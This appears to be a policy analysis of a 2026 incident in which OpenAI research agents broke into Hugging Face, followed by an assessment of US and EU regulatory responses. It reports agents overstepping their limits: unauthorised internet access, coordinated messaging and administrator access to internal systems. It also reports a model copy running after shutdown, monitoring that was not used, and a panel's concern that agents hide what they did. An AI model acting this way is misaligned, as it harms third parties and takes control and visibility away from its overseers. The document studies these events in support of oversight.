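Most of what outsiders know comes from the company itself, chiefly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, combined OpenAI's disclosures with other documents. The two accounts give this sequence:

| Date | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
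|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission and exchanged messages | An OpenAI team noticed but did not stop the work |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | A monitoring alert went off; staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–8 July | Had gained administrator access to an internal service | Security staff repaired and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
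| 16 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in; it told Hugging Face and the public |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the research models, then found one copy still running on the 29th |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the break-in. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face described the losses as "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets", and had found no sign that anyone had altered its public models. OpenAI said its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

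The agents were mostly looking for answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the break-in. OpenAI had not given the agents a good way to stop and report that a task was impossible.

OpenAI took almost eight weeks from the first sighting to understand what its agents had done. The leaders who handled the July repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of it in May. The maker of the affected software heard about one flaw in early July, but Hugging Face heard nothing from OpenAI until after making its own announcement.

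### Three explanations

Nguyen and colleagues blame OpenAI's management. They argue that people at the company set the agents' goals and limits, that nothing suggests the agents could not be controlled, and that talk of "rogue" agents helps the company avoid responsibility. OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI later concluded the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

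The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts part of both accounts. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are improving more slowly than capabilities. It is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did.

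OpenAI's tests after the incident support the management explanation. Models were more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. The company also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but it did not run it on the tests involved in the incident. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after learning what had happened.

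Evidence also suggests that training contributed. Both attempts to probe the surrounding systems and unauthorised messages between agents became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model. Better security would have contained this behaviour but would not have removed the tendency towards it.

*On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) points out that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers, so the company could still switch them off. The panel does not dispute this, but it warns that stopping these agents does not guarantee that more capable ones could be stopped. It gives no probability of a worse outcome. An official can therefore cite the incident as evidence that a developer lost track of its agents for weeks, but not that people could no longer stop them.

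### Other companies' incidents

Anthropic did not notice the incidents described earlier until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) compare the two disclosures in *Who Can Say No?* and ask who at each company had the authority to stop a test.

By November, other companies and outside researchers had disclosed at least a dozen more security incidents involving OpenAI, according to Nguyen and colleagues. In October, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). This prompted the White House task force's first action, the instruction to report incidents.

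### Washington chooses a pledge

The first reactions in the United States included questions from Congress, an industry pledge and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence", according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. In September the heads of several leading developers said that the technology was advancing too fast and that no company could slow down alone.

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress to make safety rules mandatory before adjourning. The proposed rules included common methods for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports, monitoring for misalignment, and alignment tests before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Developers would also have to give prompt written notice whenever a model got around security controls. If that duty had existed in May,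 OpenAI would probably have had to report its own agents.

OpenAI also backed four California bills, two of which Governor Newsom had signed the day before. Stanciuc says that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind. A large developer can afford everything on this list more easily than a small one, though that does not make the measures bad.

A week later twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, sent Senate leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They agreed with OpenAI that rules should be binding and outside evaluation compulsory, but put more weight on who writes the rules, asking that "the government, not AI companies" set the standards. They also asked Congress to let states go further than federal law, so that a weak national law would not replace stronger state ones.

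Congress adopted neither proposal. Opponents in the Senate blocked a bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner on 29 September, the day the White House announced its accord. Lau, Frame and colleagues counted two AI safety bills that Republican senators kept off the fast track that month. One objection is usually enough to keep a bill off the fast track, so these failures don't show how a full vote would have gone.

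The companies that signed the accord promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to have independent auditors assess whether the models work as intended, and to have a board committee review progress. They also promised to work to stop models from hacking into other systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They face no penalty for breaking these promises. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start", and President Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

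The public would have supported something stronger. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A poll measures political pressure, not danger, but that pressure affects how seriously companies take the threat of a law.

Investigators have begun to use existing law against individual companies. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries into the OpenAI incident by the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and attorneys general in several states, including California, Alabama and Montana. These inquiries are the start of firm-level escalation, while the accord has left industry-wide oversight voluntary. They may eventually establish whether OpenAI broke a consumer protection or computer-fraud law, but they are less suited to deciding how every developer should test its agents.

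The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its members met the six companies again on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines.

### Does the government already approve models?

Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote that the MONITOR Act, which would require a licence before release, would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that developers wait for some kind of clearance. But according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the June 2026 executive order gives officials no authority to approve or block a release. Companies may choose to give national security agencies up to 30 days' early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks.

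A company that declined would not violate that order. Companies might still cooperate because they want government contracts or fear a stricter law. But officials should not rely on this cooperation as they would on a licence, because either side can end it whenever it loses interest.

A review before release, whether voluntary or compulsory, would not have prevented the OpenAI incident, because the main model was for internal research and OpenAI had no plans to release it. Such reviews do not cover what a developer does with a model that stays inside the company.

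### Brussels sends questions

The EU responded faster on paper, mainly because its law already existed. Reports differ on when the AI Office first used its new powers and on how many companies it wrote to. Mätzler dates the first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", to 24 August. The AI Office asked whether providers had prepared the required documents and had either signed the Code of Practice or complied in some other way. It also asked providers of the most advanced models about their duties to test for and reduce serious risks.

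The AI Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other firms' models. These channels should help it learn about problems that providers don't report.

The requests came 34 days after OpenAI's disclosure, but they probably had more to do with the date the powers began. The Commission's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents were a more direct response. In November, campaigners were still urging the Commission to move on to model evaluations and fines. It appears to have issued no fines by early December.

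The absence of fines does not mean that enforcement has failed, because the AI Office had held its powers for only four months and a regulator that follows the enforcement pyramid would start with questions. Unlike the White House task force's questions, the AI Office's are backed by fines for false answers. By mid-2027 it should be easier to judge whether the AI Office is willing to go beyond questions.

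### The five signals

The capability signal is present because agents broke into a real company's servers, which is harder than breaking into a simulated network. The agents had reduced safeguards, used an unusually large amount of computation, and pooled their work, so a single agent in ordinary use may be much less dangerous. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, so the signal is mainly about the industry.

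Incidents have also clearly occurred at more than one company, but it is harder to say whether they are becoming more frequent. Companies began searching their records only after July, and nobody has published the number of incidents relative to the amount of work agents do. A regulator could fairly conclude that developers had missed incidents before, but not that agents had suddenly become less reliable.

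The evidence on developers' conduct is disputed. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and let testing continue. Duball cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks in August and gave its work to other groups. OpenAI also dismissed three researchers who had raised concerns, which Nguyen and colleagues find telling. None of this proves that OpenAI cares less about safety than before, since a reorganisation can move the same people to more suitable teams and a dismissal can have several causes. No company had broken a dated commitment under the accord by early December, because none had yet come due.

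Coverage is incomplete, but nobody has tested whether the gap matters yet. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Amazon or Microsoft, although Amazon signed the EU's Code of Practice and Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September. The signal would be present if any of these non-signatories had a model as capable as the weakest signatory's, and the US government could find out by running the same tests on their models. If OpenAI is right about how fast other models are catching up, the gap will soon matter.

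Loss of visibility is present, both inside and outside OpenAI. In July, the company's managers could not see what their agents were doing, and they found a copy still running six days after they had shut the models down. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described industry leaders pressing for an explanation that the company would not yet give. The technical report came out a month later.

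METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated independently but did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in extended or how well the company had investigated it, which are three of the things a regulator would most want to know. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. This should help, as long as the companies keep the promise and the evaluators can publish what they find.

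### Whether a trigger would have fired in time

The dates from OpenAI also allow a rough test of the invented Authority's table. Under that table, three near misses of one type in a quarter would require a company to confine its agents within three days. OpenAI's staff had warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Even if they had reported all three, the requirement would not have applied, because the first two fell in the second quarter and the last in the third.

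A rolling window of 90 days would correct this flaw in the table. The trigger would then have fired on 5 July, and the agents would have had to be in isolated networks by 8 July, a narrow margin of two days before they turned to Hugging Face. The 5 July date assumes that OpenAI would have recognised the three events as the same kind of problem and reported each one promptly, but the people who handled the third did not know what the first had meant. A reporting duty would therefore have to cover any unauthorised access by an agent, even if the company thinks it trivial. The regulator would then receive many unimportant reports and would need enough staff to read them.

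The trigger for a single intrusion would have added less. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so the order to confine them would have been due by 23 July, the day OpenAI shut down the research models anyway. An inspection might have found the last running copy sooner.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed intrusions in July, which could have set off the trigger for incidents across companies. The government would then have had to publish a draft law by about the end of September, when the White House instead announced a pledge. An independent panel might have found the causes unrelated, since OpenAI's agents had defeated working restrictions, while someone had connected Anthropic's tests to the internet by mistake. But neither company noticed the intrusions as they happened, and a draft law could have addressed that shared weakness.

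Anyone can choose a threshold that fits known events, so this exercise can't prove that the table would work next time. It does show how much any such table depends on early reports. Before 16 July, no government had a formal right to know what OpenAI's staff had seen, and no official could have acted on it.

### The case that voluntary measures are working

A supporter of the accord can point to how the companies behaved once they understood the problem. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within about a day of linking its agents to the attack, and five weeks later it published a long report that included its own mistakes. It put its largest planned training run on hold. Its staff must now pause any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic searched its records without being ordered to and temporarily paused some training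 (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*). Six companies agreed to outside audits within ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, sooner than any new federal law could have taken effect.

Existing laws did not prevent the incident either, but that is weak evidence about how a well-designed and enforced law would have done. California's disclosure law, in force since January, does not set rules for how a company runs its tests. The EU's duties for advanced models had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not punish anyone until August, and it is uncertain how far the EU's rules reach a research model that a company never sells.

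The order of events also weakens this case. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in when OpenAI came forward, and investigators would probably have traced it eventually. OpenAI deserves credit for the detail of its report, but the incident is not a clear example of a company volunteering bad news that nobody else could have found.

### The case that the threshold has passed

Those who want binding rules can point to what OpenAI did before it understood the problem. It could have stopped the work in late May, on 27 June and in early July, but continued each time. It also ran these tests without monitoring and safeguards it already had, which its own later testing showed would have made the break-in much less likely. OpenAI says it should have responded earlier and that it now has clearer rules on who can stop a run, but no law obliges it to keep those rules.

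The hazard also meets most of the conditions for a specific rule. There is a known path from an unmonitored test to a break-in, several companies have had the problem, and isolation and monitoring are known to reduce it. Requiring developers to monitor agents during internal tests would cost them little compared with training a frontier model. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for its more capable models and has asked Congress to make monitoring for misalignment compulsory.

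OpenAI's security staff may have received hundreds of alerts that resembled the one on 27 June but turned out to be harmless. Nobody outside the company knows how many, so outsiders can't tell how often a duty to stop would have interrupted useful work needlessly. Inquiries into failed banks have the same gap. The incident supports licensing much less than it supports a duty to stop, because officials would have been judging models for release and this one was never going to be released.

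On the whole, the record suggests that voluntary measures work well for getting companies to explain an accident after it is public, but poorly for getting them to act on early signs that only they can see. Acting on early signs matters more when the harm might be irreversible.

### What the winter deadlines can show

The September accord had no dates. According to Stan, the six companies agreed to the following on 3 December. The last column lists what an official would still need to find out.

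| Date | Commitment | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Can the team stop a training run or a test? |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What may the auditor see and publish, and when must it finish? |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Does it cover models that the company never releases? |
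| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Would they have stopped OpenAI's tests in early July? |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent board members check whether the company is complying | What did the committee see, and what did it change? |

A careless company could do almost everything in the middle column. Suppose there are 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones, and that 95 of the careful and 85 of the careless meet the December deadline. Of the 180 that meet it, 95 are careful, or about 53 percent, so an official who thought a company was 50 percent likely to be careful would learn almost nothing from seeing it meet the deadline. Of the 20 that miss it, only 5 are careful, or 25 percent, so the official would learn much more from a missed deadline.

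The questions in the last column would better separate careful companies from careless ones. If, to use made-up figures, 80 of the careful companies and 20 of the careless ones let their auditor publish its findings without their approval, a company that does so has an 80 percent chance of being careful. An official can apply the same reasoning to any promise by asking how many careless companies would also keep it.

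A company could miss a commitment for an innocent reason. Few organisations are competent to audit a frontier developer, and six companies are looking for an auditor in the same month, so an audit contract signed in mid-January would be a weak signal. Companies would have less excuse for failing to appoint an internal team or publish a roadmap. They agreed only to aim for a board meeting, so they could hardly break that commitment.

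If all six companies meet both deadlines, it will show that the accord can produce organisational changes on time. That would improve on a pledge without dates and weaken the argument that companies signed only for publicity. It would not show that the auditors had found anything or that any agent was better contained. Only the audits can provide that evidence, and they have no deadline.

The White House has not announced any consequence for a company that misses a deadline. An official who wants the dates to work as triggers should decide before 31 December what will follow a miss. For example, the government could publish the company's name within a week and ask Congress for a compulsory audit if the company still has no auditor by the end of February. If a company misses a date and nothing happens, the other five will expect no consequence for missing the next one.
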